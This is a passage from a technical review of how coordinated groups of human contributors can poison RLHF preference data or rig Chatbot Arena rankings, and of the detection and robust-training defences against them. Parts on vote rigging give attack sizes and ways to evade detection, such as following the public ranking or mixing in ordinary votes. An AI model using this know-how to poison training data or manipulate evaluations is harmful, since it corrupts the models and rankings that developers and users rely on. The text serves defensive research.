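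Those examples have to target the right bias. For length bias, Min and colleagues used pairs in which a short, helpful answer had won. As few as 50 examples could be enough, but the method did much worse when they came from a different dataset. A developer would need some idea of what the coalition was promoting before collecting the examples. On a contested subject, someone also has to decide which verdicts to trust, and an honest contributor who disagrees with those verdicts will look biased.

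### When the outlier is honest

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, checked whom these scores remove. Of the 22 datasets they considered, they could use only the two in which many people had answered the same questions and someone had already identified the spammers. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, rated the safety of chatbot conversations. In the other, 207 crowd workers, 40 of them spammers, gave opinions about their working conditions.

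They ranked people by MACE, by average agreement with others, and by CrowdTruth, a score that partly allows for ambiguous items. All three methods often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. Removing fewer than 5% of contributors worked best, and removing more moved the average answers away from those of the genuine contributors. In the survey of crowd workers, no cut-off classified people more accurately than keeping everyone.

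Most of the spammers answered much like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to repeat one answer, but agreement scores work best against random clicking. If the repeated answer is also the most common one, the spammer can get a higher agreement score than a thoughtful dissenter. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding evidence from outside the answers, such as time spent on each task.

Removing outliers can also do more damage than the coalition did. In the version of the running example where honest contributors vary, removing every account with at least 16 votes for the attribute lowers the pooled rate from 51.5% to about 48%. This is further from the honest average of 50% than the coalition had moved it, because the filter removes more than 300 honest people who like the attribute and nobody who dislikes it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the tuned model would include the attribute in about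 30% of its answers, compared with 65% if no accounts were removed and 50% if there had been no coalition.

Also removing equally extreme accounts on the other side brings the pooled rate back to about 50.5%. But this removes about 14% of the honest contributors, the ones with the strongest views.

Ghafouri and colleagues reported a shift of this kind in real harm ratings in April 2026. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harm of prompts from 0 to 100. For each person, they compared how much the ratings varied within a theme with how much a random selection of that person's ratings varied. They split people at the median of this measure, then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50.

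Dropping the less consistent raters flipped the majority harm judgment on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, so a model trained only on their judgments would probably be stricter. According to the paper's appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half voted and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did, so the 18.6% may combine the flips from both votes.

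The consistent raters may not have been better. Someone who gives every prompt in a theme the same high score looks more consistent than someone who separates mild cases from severe ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found that consistency varied continuously, with no separate group of bad raters, and that personal characteristics such as age or politics explained almost none of the variation. They leave open whether filtering by consistency produces a better reward model.

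### Noise or information

An older disagreement about what a dissenting label means underlies these methods. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the standard view, in which people prefer one answer in a pair to the other with a fixed probability, and each label is a noisy sample of that probability. On this view, the noise averages out with enough labels, and removing unreliable people speeds this up. The improvement that Huang and colleagues measured supports this approach, at least when the goal is a generally helpful model.

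The opposing view treats disagreement as part of what the developer should try to learn. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces this view to work by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who argued that people often disagree because an item is ambiguous. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski later found that when people judged whether one sentence follows from another, disagreement persisted as more ratings were collected, whereas pure noise would have averaged out.

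*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of this literature, argues that majority voting silences minorities on subjects such as toxicity and safety. It also criticises the usual agreement statistics because a project can improve them by removing people who disagree.

Both views fit some of the evidence. In PRISM, another dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A developer doesn't need to preserve that inconsistency as a minority opinion. But a person who consistently finds a joke offensive when others don't is giving the developer information, and the Dawid-Skene method would count that judgment as an error.

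In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to keep such differences while removing careless work. Their model extends MACE by estimating a separate true label for each group of contributors. In simulations with 150 people, a fifth of them in a minority, Dawid-Skene, MACE and three other methods got more of the minority's labels wrong as the two groups disagreed on more items. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's labels. Its estimates of individual competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

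NUTMEG uses each contributor's group membership, which comes either from a questionnaire or from how they label. Sybil accounts can give any answers on a questionnaire, and if groups are inferred from labels, accounts that vote alike could form their own protected group.

Votes alone can't distinguish a coalition from an honest minority with the same preference. If an honest 5% of contributors chose the attribute 80% of the time, their votes would follow the same distribution as coalition members' votes, and the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1. A developer would have to look for other differences, such as shared devices, bulk sign-ups or signs that the accounts are working together.

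## Detecting groups that act together

A coalition can stand out as a group even when each member looks ordinary. Take the version of the running example in which 750 of the 5,000 accounts favour an attribute with a tilt of 0.1. A typical member's own test score is only 0.9. But the 750 accounts cast 15,000 votes between them, and about 9,000 go to the attribute, where indifferent voters would give it 7,500. For $m$ accounts with $k$ labels each, the pooled score is

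$$2\delta\sqrt{mk} = 2 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{750 \times 20} \approx 24.$$

Chance would almost never produce a score that high. Pooling also weakens the effect of honest variation, because differences between individual contributors largely average out over 750 people. If honest contributors' rates again vary with a standard deviation of 0.15, the pooled score falls only to about 15.

### The selection trap

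This calculation assumes that the developer already knows which 750 accounts to pool. Suppose instead that there are 5,000 accounts, all honest and indifferent to the attribute, and the developer pools the 750 with the most votes for it. By luck alone, these accounts average 1.55 standard deviations above the mean. Their pooled score is $1.55 \times \sqrt{750} \approx 43$, well above the real coalition's 24.

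The developer can correct for luck by picking accounts on their first 20 labels and scoring them on their next 20. The score of a group of lucky honest accounts then falls to about zero, while a real coalition's does not. About 310 coalition members and 560 honest accounts would have at least 13 of their first 20 votes for the attribute, and their next 20 votes each would give a pooled score of about 9.

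But fresh labels don't correct for honest differences in taste. With the same honest variation as before and no coalition, the 750 most tilted accounts would still score about 46 on fresh labels, because people who like the attribute keep liking it. The developer therefore needs some reason to group accounts other than their tilt. Shared devices and payment details are one such reason, and the others have to come from the labeling work itself.

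### Agreement on the same comparisons

On a near-tie, two coalition members agree more often than two honest contributors, but only by $2\delta^2$, which is 18 percentage points at a tilt of $\delta = 0.3$ and 2 points at 0.1. With 5,000 accounts there are about 12.5 million pairs to check, so the cut-off must be about 5.2 standard deviations above the honest average if only one honest pair is expected to pass it. A typical pair of members would reach that cut-off after about 210 shared comparisons at a tilt of 0.3, and about 17,000 at 0.1.

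In the running example, no two accounts label the same comparison. Even with five labels per comparison, only about one pair of accounts in 60 would share one. Other crowdsourcing projects have collected more labels per item. The four standard datasets used in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) have 10 or 20. In one of them, with 164 workers and 800 items, random assignment would still give two workers only about three items in common.

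Clustering gets more out of sparse data by comparing each worker's whole pattern of agreement. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, proceed as follows:

1. For every two workers, calculate how often they gave the same answer to the items both of them labelled.
2. Put these rates in a table and separate its regular pattern from isolated oddities. If honest workers err independently, $K^2$ numbers per worker are enough to explain their agreement with everyone else, where $K$ is the number of possible answers.
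3. Reconstruct each worker's column of the table from other workers' columns, and split the workers into two clusters according to who helps to reconstruct whom.
4. Treat the larger cluster as honest, or the one that contains a person the platform trusts.
5. Merge the other cluster's labels into one vote per item, and combine that vote with the honest labels.

In the main simulation, 60 workers each labelled about a fifth of 5,000 items, so any two workers had about 200 items in common. The colluders gave the same wrong answer on a chosen set of items. When they answered everything else correctly, the method identified them almost perfectly. When they made ordinary mistakes elsewhere, it identified them only if they were numerous or had corrupted a large part of the data. If they corrupted few items, as a careful coalition probably would, the method put everyone in one cluster and detected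 nothing.

Some methods specify exactly how much overlap they need. *SERENE* (Esmaeili and Mtibaa, 2024) checks for collusion among servers whose processing power is rented out. It sends an old task to servers that haven't seen it, and raises an alarm if two servers agree on a result that differs from the majority's. It then collects answers until every pair of servers has worked on eight tasks together, links the servers in a graph by how often they agreed, and cuts the graph in two. To decide which half is honest, it retests servers on tasks where members of both halves gave the same answer. Esmaeili and Mtibaa report average accuracy gains over an earlier method of 50% in detecting collusion and 60% in identifying colluders, and say the system works even when 90% of servers collude.

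With three labels per comparison, having every pair of 5,000 contributors meet on eight comparisons would take about 20,000 labels from each contributor, a thousand times as many as in the running example. The alarm also depends on each task having one right answer. On a contested comparison, two honest people who take the minority view would set it off immediately.

Dong, Li and Wang (2021) argue in *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* that nobody can detect collusion without some true labels, and their method pays for trusted answers when it needs them. The claim is plainly right if everyone colludes, since perfect agreement then looks like perfect accuracy. Traganitis and Giannakis avoid the problem by assuming an honest majority or one trusted worker, and Esmaeili and Mtibaa by assuming that colluders sometimes answer honestly. When preferences differ, even a trusted answer would show only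 what the trusted person prefers.

### Text, timing and gradients

Other kinds of evidence don't require two people to judge the same pair. Contributors who write prompts or answers may reuse each other's text. MinHash, which Andrei Broder introduced in 1997, finds near-copies without comparing every document with every other. It breaks each text into short overlapping runs of words, applies many scrambling functions to them, and keeps the smallest value from each function. The share of these values that two texts have in common estimates the share of word runs they have in common, $s$. The program then sorts the values into $b$ bands of $r$ and compares only texts that match throughout at least one band, which happens with probability

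$$1 - (1 - s^r)^b.$$

With 20 bands of five hashes each, MinHash detects 99.96% of pairs that share 80% of their word runs, 47% of those that share half, and 5% of those that share 30%. Rewriting a text lowers $s$, and a language model can do it in seconds. Using the same template also raises $s$ for honest workers. MinHash can't help with preference votes unless the platform also asks for a written reason.

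SynchroTrap, which Qiang Cao and colleagues described in 2014, uses the timing of actions to find groups of malicious accounts. It counts two actions as a match if they have the same target or network address and occur close together in time. It then calculates what share of two accounts' actions match, links accounts above a threshold, and reports large clusters. In one month at Facebook and Instagram, it found more than two million malicious accounts, with a reported precision above 99%. It flags accounts only if they act together repeatedly. The method is less suited to annotation work because honest contractors often log in together when a new batch of tasks opens. A coalition of attackers can also spread its votes over weeks, since preference training does not require them to arrive at once.

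A third method compares what the contributions do to the model. In federated learning, many devices train one model by sending in proposed changes to its weights instead of their data. FoolsGold, a defence that Clement Fung, Chris Yoon and Ivan Beschastnikh released in 2018, reduces the influence of devices whose proposals are too alike. The server adds up each device's past updates to get a total, $H_i$, and measures the cosine similarity between every two totals, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Device $i$ then gets the weight

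$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \ne i} \cos(H_i, H_j).$$

FoolsGold also protects honest devices that happen to resemble a sybil, and pushes each device's weight towards 0 or 1. In Fung and colleagues' tests, it largely stopped groups of sybils with a common aim, even when they heavily outnumbered the honest devices. It can't recognise a lone attacker, because no other device sends similar updates. Sybils can add noise to make their updates look less alike, so FoolsGold compares mainly the model parameters that most affect the output. FoolsGold did worse in a 2020 study of image models by Chulin Xie and colleagues, in which each attacker taught the model a different part of one trigger.

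A developer could apply the same idea to preference data by adding up the gradients of each account's labels. Members would need no comparisons in common, but they would need long records before they looked alike. Suppose the attribute makes up a fraction $c$ of the length of each label's gradient, and the rest points in unrelated directions. Two members then have an expected similarity of roughly

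$$\frac{x}{1+x}, \qquad x = k(2\delta c)^2.$$

With $c = 0.1$ and a tilt of 0.1, that is 0.008 after 20 labels each and 0.44 after 2,000. Real honest contributors would also resemble one another, because most prefer helpful answers, so the developer would have to subtract that common part first.

### Honest groups that agree

Each of these methods can flag people who never conspired. Contractors trained by the same person may make the same unusual choices. People from one country may share a view of politeness or blasphemy, and they also tend to be awake at the same hours. If a guideline makes 750 contractors favour hedged answers with a tilt of 0.1, their pooled score will be 24, the same as the coalition's.

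The score shows only that the lean is real. A developer can look for the cause by checking whether the lean began when the guideline changed, or whether new staff under the same guideline acquire it. A lean on one political subject would be much harder to explain innocently if the accounts shared a payment address but no language, employer or instructions. Where the cause remains unclear, the developer can merge the group's labels into one vote, as Traganitis and Giannakis do. This avoids banning anyone, but an honest minority would still lose most of its votes.

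### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

The best measurements of organised voting come from Chatbot Arena, a public site now called Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names and adds the vote to a Bradley-Terry ranking. Two studies from January 2025 simulated rigging on about 1.7 million past votes.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that simple word counts could identify the model behind an answer with more than 95% accuracy. Their simulated attacker voted only when the chosen model appeared. Among the top five models, moving up one place took between 322 and 1,236 votes, and moving from fifth to first took 3,127. Casting those 3,127 votes required about 206,000 prompts, because most head-to-head comparisons didn't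 include the chosen model. The model ranked 129th needed only 381 votes to rise four places, because it had far fewer genuine votes.

Rigging takes fewer prompts if the attacker votes in every battle. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, pointed out that Bradley-Terry scores all depend on each other, so a vote between two other models can also change the score of the attacker's target model. The table gives the average gain for six models, which started at an average rank of 92, when the attacker knows every model's identity.

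| Battles entered | Votes only in the model's own battles | Votes in every battle |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 place | 5 places |
| 20,000 | 5 places | 10 places |
| 50,000 | 13 places | 22 places |

Adding 100,000 genuine votes reduced the gains by about one place. Voting in every battle raised 22 other models, many near the top, by only about two places on average, and one model in fourth place didn't move.

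Both studies tested a way to catch abnormal voters, which Huang and colleagues had designed for the site:

1. Use past votes to estimate how likely an ordinary visitor is to vote for each model.
2. Multiply these probabilities over all of one visitor's votes to get a likelihood, $L$, and calculate $T = -2\ln L$, which is high for an unusual record.
3. Simulate many ordinary visitors with the same number of votes.
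4. Flag the visitor if fewer than 1% of the simulated records have a $T$ at least as high.

The test detected an attacker who voted randomly in battles between other models. It failed when the attacker followed the public ranking in those battles, because ordinary visitors vote in roughly the same way. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing a slightly altered ranking so that voters who copy it can be detected. Larger alterations improved detection but made the published ranking less accurate.

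Min and colleagues found that suspending visitors who gave the same verdict up to 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack, but the rule did not catch random verdicts. The likelihood test caught one of their two attacks that used every battle. When about a fifth of that attack's votes were ordinary ones, however, detection fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. The other attack was hard to detect even without ordinary votes mixed in.

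They also tried to filter votes instead of voters, by discarding any vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, based on past results. The two attacks still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under a much looser filter. The strict filter also discards honest votes. If one model normally beats another 75% of the time, the filter deletes the quarter of honest votes that favor the weaker model.

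### What has changed since 2025

When Huang and colleagues wrote, the site already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users, and it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA. Its operators knew of no attempt to rig the live ranking. By April 2025, the site also limited votes per network address and removed duplicate prompts, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025).

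Arena's later documents describe its ranking method in more detail than its security. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated in April 2026, covers the public ranking code and corrections for how often each model appears, but not vote rigging. Arena's *FAQ* invites people to submit as many votes as they like. Recent entries in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* mostly announce new models. None of these documents gives a detection rate, so outsiders can't tell how well the 2025 attacks would still work.

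Arena's main text ranking has become harder to move because it contains more votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used about 100,000 public votes on 55 models and found that fewer than 2,000 rigged votes could raise a model two or three places. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. The main text ranking now has more than five million votes, so the same share would be about 100,000 rigged votes. Arena's rankings for code and search have far fewer votes. Rankings on other preference sites may be no sturdier. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found similar fragility in votes on images, web design and search.

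Fleisig and colleagues also found that a group can raise its chosen model's rank without casting false votes, by repeatedly writing prompts in a language that suits the model and then voting honestly. Adding up to 10,000 such battles raised some models by 15 places, and prompts in Hungarian moved one from 33rd to 18th. A test for abnormal votes would not detect this, because the votes would all be honest judgments of the answers. The manipulation can be countered by sorting prompts into categories and giving each category a fixed weight, but similar gains were possible with categories less obvious than language, such as prompts that call for creativity.

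### From a leaderboard to preference data

The cost of an attack works in much the same way in both settings. Huang and colleagues write it as

$$\lceil N/m \rceil\,c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}},$$

where $N$ is the number of actions and $m$ the number allowed per account. The last term pays for a program that recognises models, which they put at about $440. A coalition that tilts preference votes wouldn't need one, because its members can read the answers and see which has the attribute. It would still need accounts, so limits on work per account and checks on new ones would raise its costs.

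The likelihood test carries over less well. Arena can learn how ordinary visitors vote because its models meet again and again, but most preference pairs are new. A developer could use a reward model's predictions in place of past results. On a near-tie, however, both verdicts have a probability of one half, so

$$T = -2\ln\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k = 2k\ln 2$$

for every possible record of $k$ votes. An account that chose the attribute 20 times out of 20 would look exactly as normal as one that chose it ten times. The developer is back to guessing the attribute. On Arena there are only about 300 models that somebody might want to promote, while a preference dataset has no such list.

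Rigged votes could also reach training data directly. Arena shares conversations with companies improving their models, and its public datasets include prompts and voting outcomes. The shared records omit personal identities, so a company that trains on them may have to rely on Arena to detect accounts that worked together.

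## Training methods that limit what a group can do

A developer who can't tell a coalition from an honest minority can still limit how far any small group moves the model. Robust aggregation does this by combining contributions so that a bounded share of bad ones can change the result only by a bounded amount. The limit applies to honest people too.

### What separate records make possible

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, worked out how well any such method can do. They had in mind phones that learn from what people type, and groups that might try to plant an embarrassing autocorrection. In their model, a developer wants to estimate a distribution, such as how often people choose each possible answer. Each source supplies $k$ samples, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the sources is malicious and can submit anything, even after seeing everyone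 else's data. The best achievable error is of order

$$\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the most that an honest source may differ from the target, whereas in earlier sections it was a contributor's attentiveness. Even with unlimited sources, no algorithm can guarantee an error below $2\eta + \varepsilon/\sqrt{2k}$.

The term $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$ reflects the benefit of keeping each account's labels together. In a pool of single votes, a rate of 51.5% looks the same whether everyone leans slightly towards an attribute or a few people lean strongly, but whole records help distinguish the two cases. If honest contributors choose the attribute half the time, their shares over 20 votes cluster around 50%, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. To make this crowd look like one with a different rate, a coalition has to change the whole distribution of shares,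 and in the running example it controls only 5% of the accounts. Longer records make the distribution narrower, so 5% of accounts can disguise only a smaller change.

A normal approximation gives the limit for the running example. A crowd with an honest rate of 50% and a coalition pulling upwards can produce the same records as a crowd with an honest rate of 51.5% and a coalition pulling downwards. The developer's safest estimate is halfway between the two rates, which is off by about 0.7 percentage points in either case.

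This protection is weaker when the labels come from many small accounts. If the same 100,000 labels came from 20,000 accounts with five each, and the coalition still held 5% of them, the limit would double to about 1.5 points, which is as far as the coalition in the running example moves the plain average. Votes from chatbot users are therefore hard to protect, because many users vote only occasionally. Under the theorem, each account is also a separate source, so someone who buys 40 accounts counts as 40 sources.

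If each honest source can differ from the target by $\eta$, more data can't guarantee an error below $\eta$, because the sources might all differ in the same direction and their data wouldn't show it.

Qiao and Valiant proved their main result only for $\varepsilon$ below 1/900, and their algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of possible answers. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) raised the limit to 40%. Its method discards some sources and averages the rest, with an error within a small logarithmic factor of the best possible. Jain and Orlitsky mention handling users who deliberately bias their feedback as one application. But both papers are about estimating a distribution, which is much simpler than training a language model.

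Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, proved a similar result for models that make predictions. If an attacker can alter a fixed share of the examples in one large dataset, no training method can approach the best possible accuracy, however much data there is. If the data instead comes from separate sources and the attacker controls fewer than half of them, a method can approach that accuracy as each source supplies more data, though adding more sources does not necessarily help.

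Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that a developer can't get this protection by merging all the data and then training robustly on the pool. Anyone who receives preference pairs without account numbers, as in HH-RLHF, therefore can't get it either.

### The median of account averages

A simple way to use the records is to calculate each account's share of votes for the attribute and take the median of these shares instead of the average. In the running example, honest shares roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 1/(2\sqrt{20}) \approx 0.112$. Nearly all of the 250 coalition accounts, with their tilt of 0.3, lie above the middle. The median therefore rises by an amount $x$ for which

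$$0.95\,\Phi(x/\sigma) = 0.5,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. This gives $x \approx 0.066\sigma$, or about 0.007. The average moves by 0.015, so the median halves the coalition's pull. With $\beta = 0.1$, the tuned model would include the attribute in 57% of its answers, rather than 65%.

Against 750 accounts with a tilt of 0.1, the median barely helps. It moves by 0.014, which leaves the tuned model at 64%. The median takes no account of how far a record lies from the middle, so it removes the advantage of extreme votes, but these 750 accounts don't rely on extreme votes. (Real shares of 20 votes move in steps of five points, so the literal median would either stay put or jump. The normal approximation smooths this out.)

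The table shows how far the median moves when records are longer, and when honest contributors' rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.15. The figures are for a coalition whose members all choose the attribute at the same rate. The average moves by 0.015 in every case.

| Labels per account | 250 accounts, tilt 0.3, honest alike | 250 accounts, tilt 0.3, honest varied | 750 accounts, tilt 0.1, honest alike | 750 accounts, tilt 0.1, honest varied |
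|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.033 |

Longer records eventually remove the coalition's influence if honest contributors are alike, but some influence always remains if they differ, much as honest disagreement limits the scores for individual accounts. In the last column, the median does worse than the average, and longer records make it worse still. When honest shares are widely spread, few lie close to the median, so 750 extra accounts on one side move it a long way.

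### Caps on each contributor

A reward model has to score any text, so a median, which needs one number per account, doesn't fit. A developer can instead limit how much each contributor affects the model's scores.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, studied votes on very large numbers of items, most of which few people rate. They wanted a rule under which removing any one voter changes an item's score by at most $L$, so that $F$ voters together can change it by at most $F \cdot L$. The average and the ordinary median both break this rule, because a single voter decides the score of an item that nobody else has rated. Allouah and colleagues' alternative is the score $z$ that minimises

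$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - \theta_n|,$$

where $\theta_n$ is the score from voter $n$. The first term holds the result near zero until enough people vote. With $L = 0.1$, one voter who gives an item 10 points moves its score to 0.1, and ten such voters move it to 1. With plenty of voters, the first term matters little and the result is close to the median.

This limit could protect obscure topics, where a few hundred votes can otherwise change what a model says. But an honest expert who is the only person to rate an item would also move its score by only 0.1. Allouah and colleagues proved the limit and tested a voting system built on it, including against voters who gave random scores, but they didn't use it to train a language model.

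Developers can also cap the number of items they accept from each contributor. In an earlier example, three accounts could supply 50 labels on a narrow topic if contributors chose their own tasks. With a cap of five labels per account on each topic, supplying those 50 labels would take ten accounts. In the running example, every account supplies 20 labels, so a cap would not reduce the coalition's share.

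*User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) measured the effect of capping how many documents each user contributes to a language model's fine-tuning data, though the aim was privacy. The researchers tried to detect whether a model had trained on a particular user's documents. On a news dataset, their test scored 77% when each user had contributed 100 documents and almost 50%, which is no better than guessing, when each had contributed five. They note that caps are practical only with many users, since the developer has to make up for the lost data.

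Caps on labels per account also shorten the contributor records that the median and similar methods depend on. A developer who has account numbers can avoid this by keeping all of a heavy contributor's labels and giving every account equal weight.

### Removing the reward for exaggeration

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing RLHF methods don't make honest labelling each contributor's best strategy. In an example adapted from the paper, one contributor cares only about detail and another only about politeness. Answer A scores ½ on both, while answer B scores ¾ on detail and 0 on politeness. If both contributors are honest, A wins with a total value of 1 against ¾. If the first contributor pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like detail, the two contributors' views on politeness cancel out and B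 wins. In the worst case, such exaggeration by one contributor can make the trained policy almost worthless to the group.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with $m$ contributors, any method that completely prevents them from gaining by misreporting may achieve only $1/m$ of the best possible average satisfaction. They used a classic theorem about elections, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular contributor or always choose between the same two options.

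Their compromise allows small gains from misreporting:

1. Fit a separate reward model to each contributor's labels, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median across contributors for each weight in those models.
3. Consider every median that the margins of error allow, and choose the policy whose worst result is best.

They call this the pessimistic median. If each contributor gives $k$ labels and the reward depends on $d$ features, nobody can gain more than about $\sqrt{d/k}$ by misreporting. This holds only if the labels cover the full range of possible policies and those policies meet a further technical condition. The chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most about

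$$\sqrt{d/m} + m\sqrt{d/k}.$$

The second term makes this guarantee useless for a large crowd of contributors with few labels each. With the running example's 5,000 contributors and 20 labels each, the term exceeds 1,000 even for a single feature, on a scale where the best policy might score around 1. The actual loss could be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is. The protection against misreporting also applies to only one contributor at a time, with everyone else's labels fixed, so it doesn't cover a coalition. All these results are proofs for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, not tests on language models.

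*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for the case where each contributor always gives the same verdict on the same pair. Contributors can then reverse a preference but can't change how strong it appears, and RLHF approximates a voting rule that nobody can gain by manipulating. The approximation is good when people have clear preferences on every question, a condition that excludes the near-ties where a small coalition has the most influence.

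### Training that tolerates bad labels

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker can change both the answers and the labels in a share $\varepsilon$ of the preference pairs. The method fits a reward model, drops the share $\varepsilon$ of pairs to which the model assigns the lowest likelihood, and refits the model to the rest. It repeats this until the fit stops improving, then uses a robust form of reinforcement learning to find a policy.

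If the data covers all relevant behaviour well, the policy's shortfall grows roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the poisoned share of the data. With weaker coverage, the proven limits on the shortfall grow with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. For a share of 5%, these two terms are 0.22 and 0.47, and other factors make the limits larger. Mandal and colleagues proved these results for simplified decision problems in which rewards and events depend linearly on known features.

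When votes are nearly tied, dropping the least likely labels can strengthen the coalition, for the same reason a loss filter can. In the running example, it would remove 5,000 votes against the attribute and raise the rate from 51.5% to 54.2%. This doesn't contradict the proof, which allows an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, but the developer would have done better to keep all the labels.

R³M, a method from Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treats bad labels as rare outliers. It gives each pair its own adjustment, $a_i$, and models the recorded verdict as

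$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma(r^+ - r^- + a_i),$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Training pays a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of adjustment, so most adjustments stay at zero. When a label strongly contradicts the reward model, a large adjustment can explain it away. The effect is to cap each label's push on the model at $\lambda$. Under ordinary training, a very surprising label pushes with a strength close to 1.

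Such a cap works best against labels that contradict a clear majority. In the running example, a cap above 0.515 would change nothing, because no label pushes that hard once the model has learned the pooled rate. A cap of 0.4 would raise the learned rate from 51.5% to about 62%, because the majority would need a larger lead before the two sides balanced.

Bukharin and colleagues proved that R³M can recover the true rewards if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A coalition that always supplies 5% of the labels breaks that condition. The researchers also tested R³M on simulated robots and on Llama-2 7B, a language model from 2023. On a dialogue dataset, DPO with R³M beat the starting model in 64% of comparisons, against 60% for ordinary DPO. On a summarisation dataset, the figures were 62% and 58%. R³M treated 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarisation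 labels as outliers. It also helped when the researchers flipped labels at random, but they didn't test coordinated votes on language models.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes dropping the $K$ pairs whose labels would change training most if reversed, regardless of which answer was preferred. That effect depends on how different the two answers are, so a developer can calculate it before training without knowing what the attacker wants. The guarantee holds only if the attacker has reversed no more than $K$ labels. A higher $K$ therefore covers larger attacks but discards more good data.

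Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 pairs from the SHP dataset with 30% of the labels reversed. When the attacker had chosen the pairs with the most impact, the method reduced a measure of distance to the cleanly trained model from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack aimed at a specific target, it improved on a comparable method by only 9%. Tests on three datasets showed a benefit when 20% to 30% of labels were false, but at smaller shares the lost data could do more harm than the attack. The 1,500 extra votes in the running example are 1.5% of the labels, well below that range. These experiments used simple models with fixed features, apart from a preliminary test with small neural networks.

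In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026), the model receives one comparison at a time and gives less weight to comparisons about which it is more uncertain. It sets each weight before receiving the label, so a false label can't increase its own influence. Ni and Lai proved that the harm grows at most in proportion to the number of false labels. They also simulated four kinds of attack, but didn't train a language model. The method seems well suited to topics that few honest contributors cover, though it would also slow learning from honest people on those topics.

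### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a way to stop a model from revealing whether its training data included a particular record, and it also limits that record's influence. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, a training method $M$ must satisfy

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{b}\,P(M(D') \in S) + \gamma$$

for every set $S$ of possible results. Here $b$ is the privacy budget, with lower values giving stronger privacy, and $\gamma$ is a small allowance for failure. The usual training method shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, then adds random noise to the sum.

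Limiting the influence of one record does little to limit a group. Even if a record is defined as all the data from one account, a privacy budget of 1 lets 250 accounts change the probability of a result by a factor of up to $e^{250}$. In the running example, replacing one account can move the pooled rate by at most 20 votes in 100,000, or 0.0002. Standard privacy noise at a budget of 1 would also be about 0.0002, and the coalition's shift of 0.015 is 75 times larger.

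Differentially private training usually limits the influence of each example, so someone who contributes many examples still has more influence. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) tested methods that give each user the same protection, however many records they supply. It tested these methods on language models, but it studied privacy, not poisoning.

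*Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect on organised groups most directly. It builds on the theory of collective action by Hardt and colleagues, in which members plant a shared signal in their data. The researchers trained classifiers on images of digits, photographs, bank customers' records and résumés, with privacy budgets from 1 to 15 and without privacy. On all four datasets, stronger privacy increased the share of the data that the group needed for its signal to work almost every time. A small language model, DistilBERT, classified the résumés, but none of the models generated text.

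Privacy strong enough to resist a large group also made the company's model less accurate, so Solanki and colleagues conclude that a company can't rely on it to prevent significant influence without making its model uncompetitive. They also proved a minimum for the group's success, and this minimum falls as the noise increases.

### When the coalition supplies half the data

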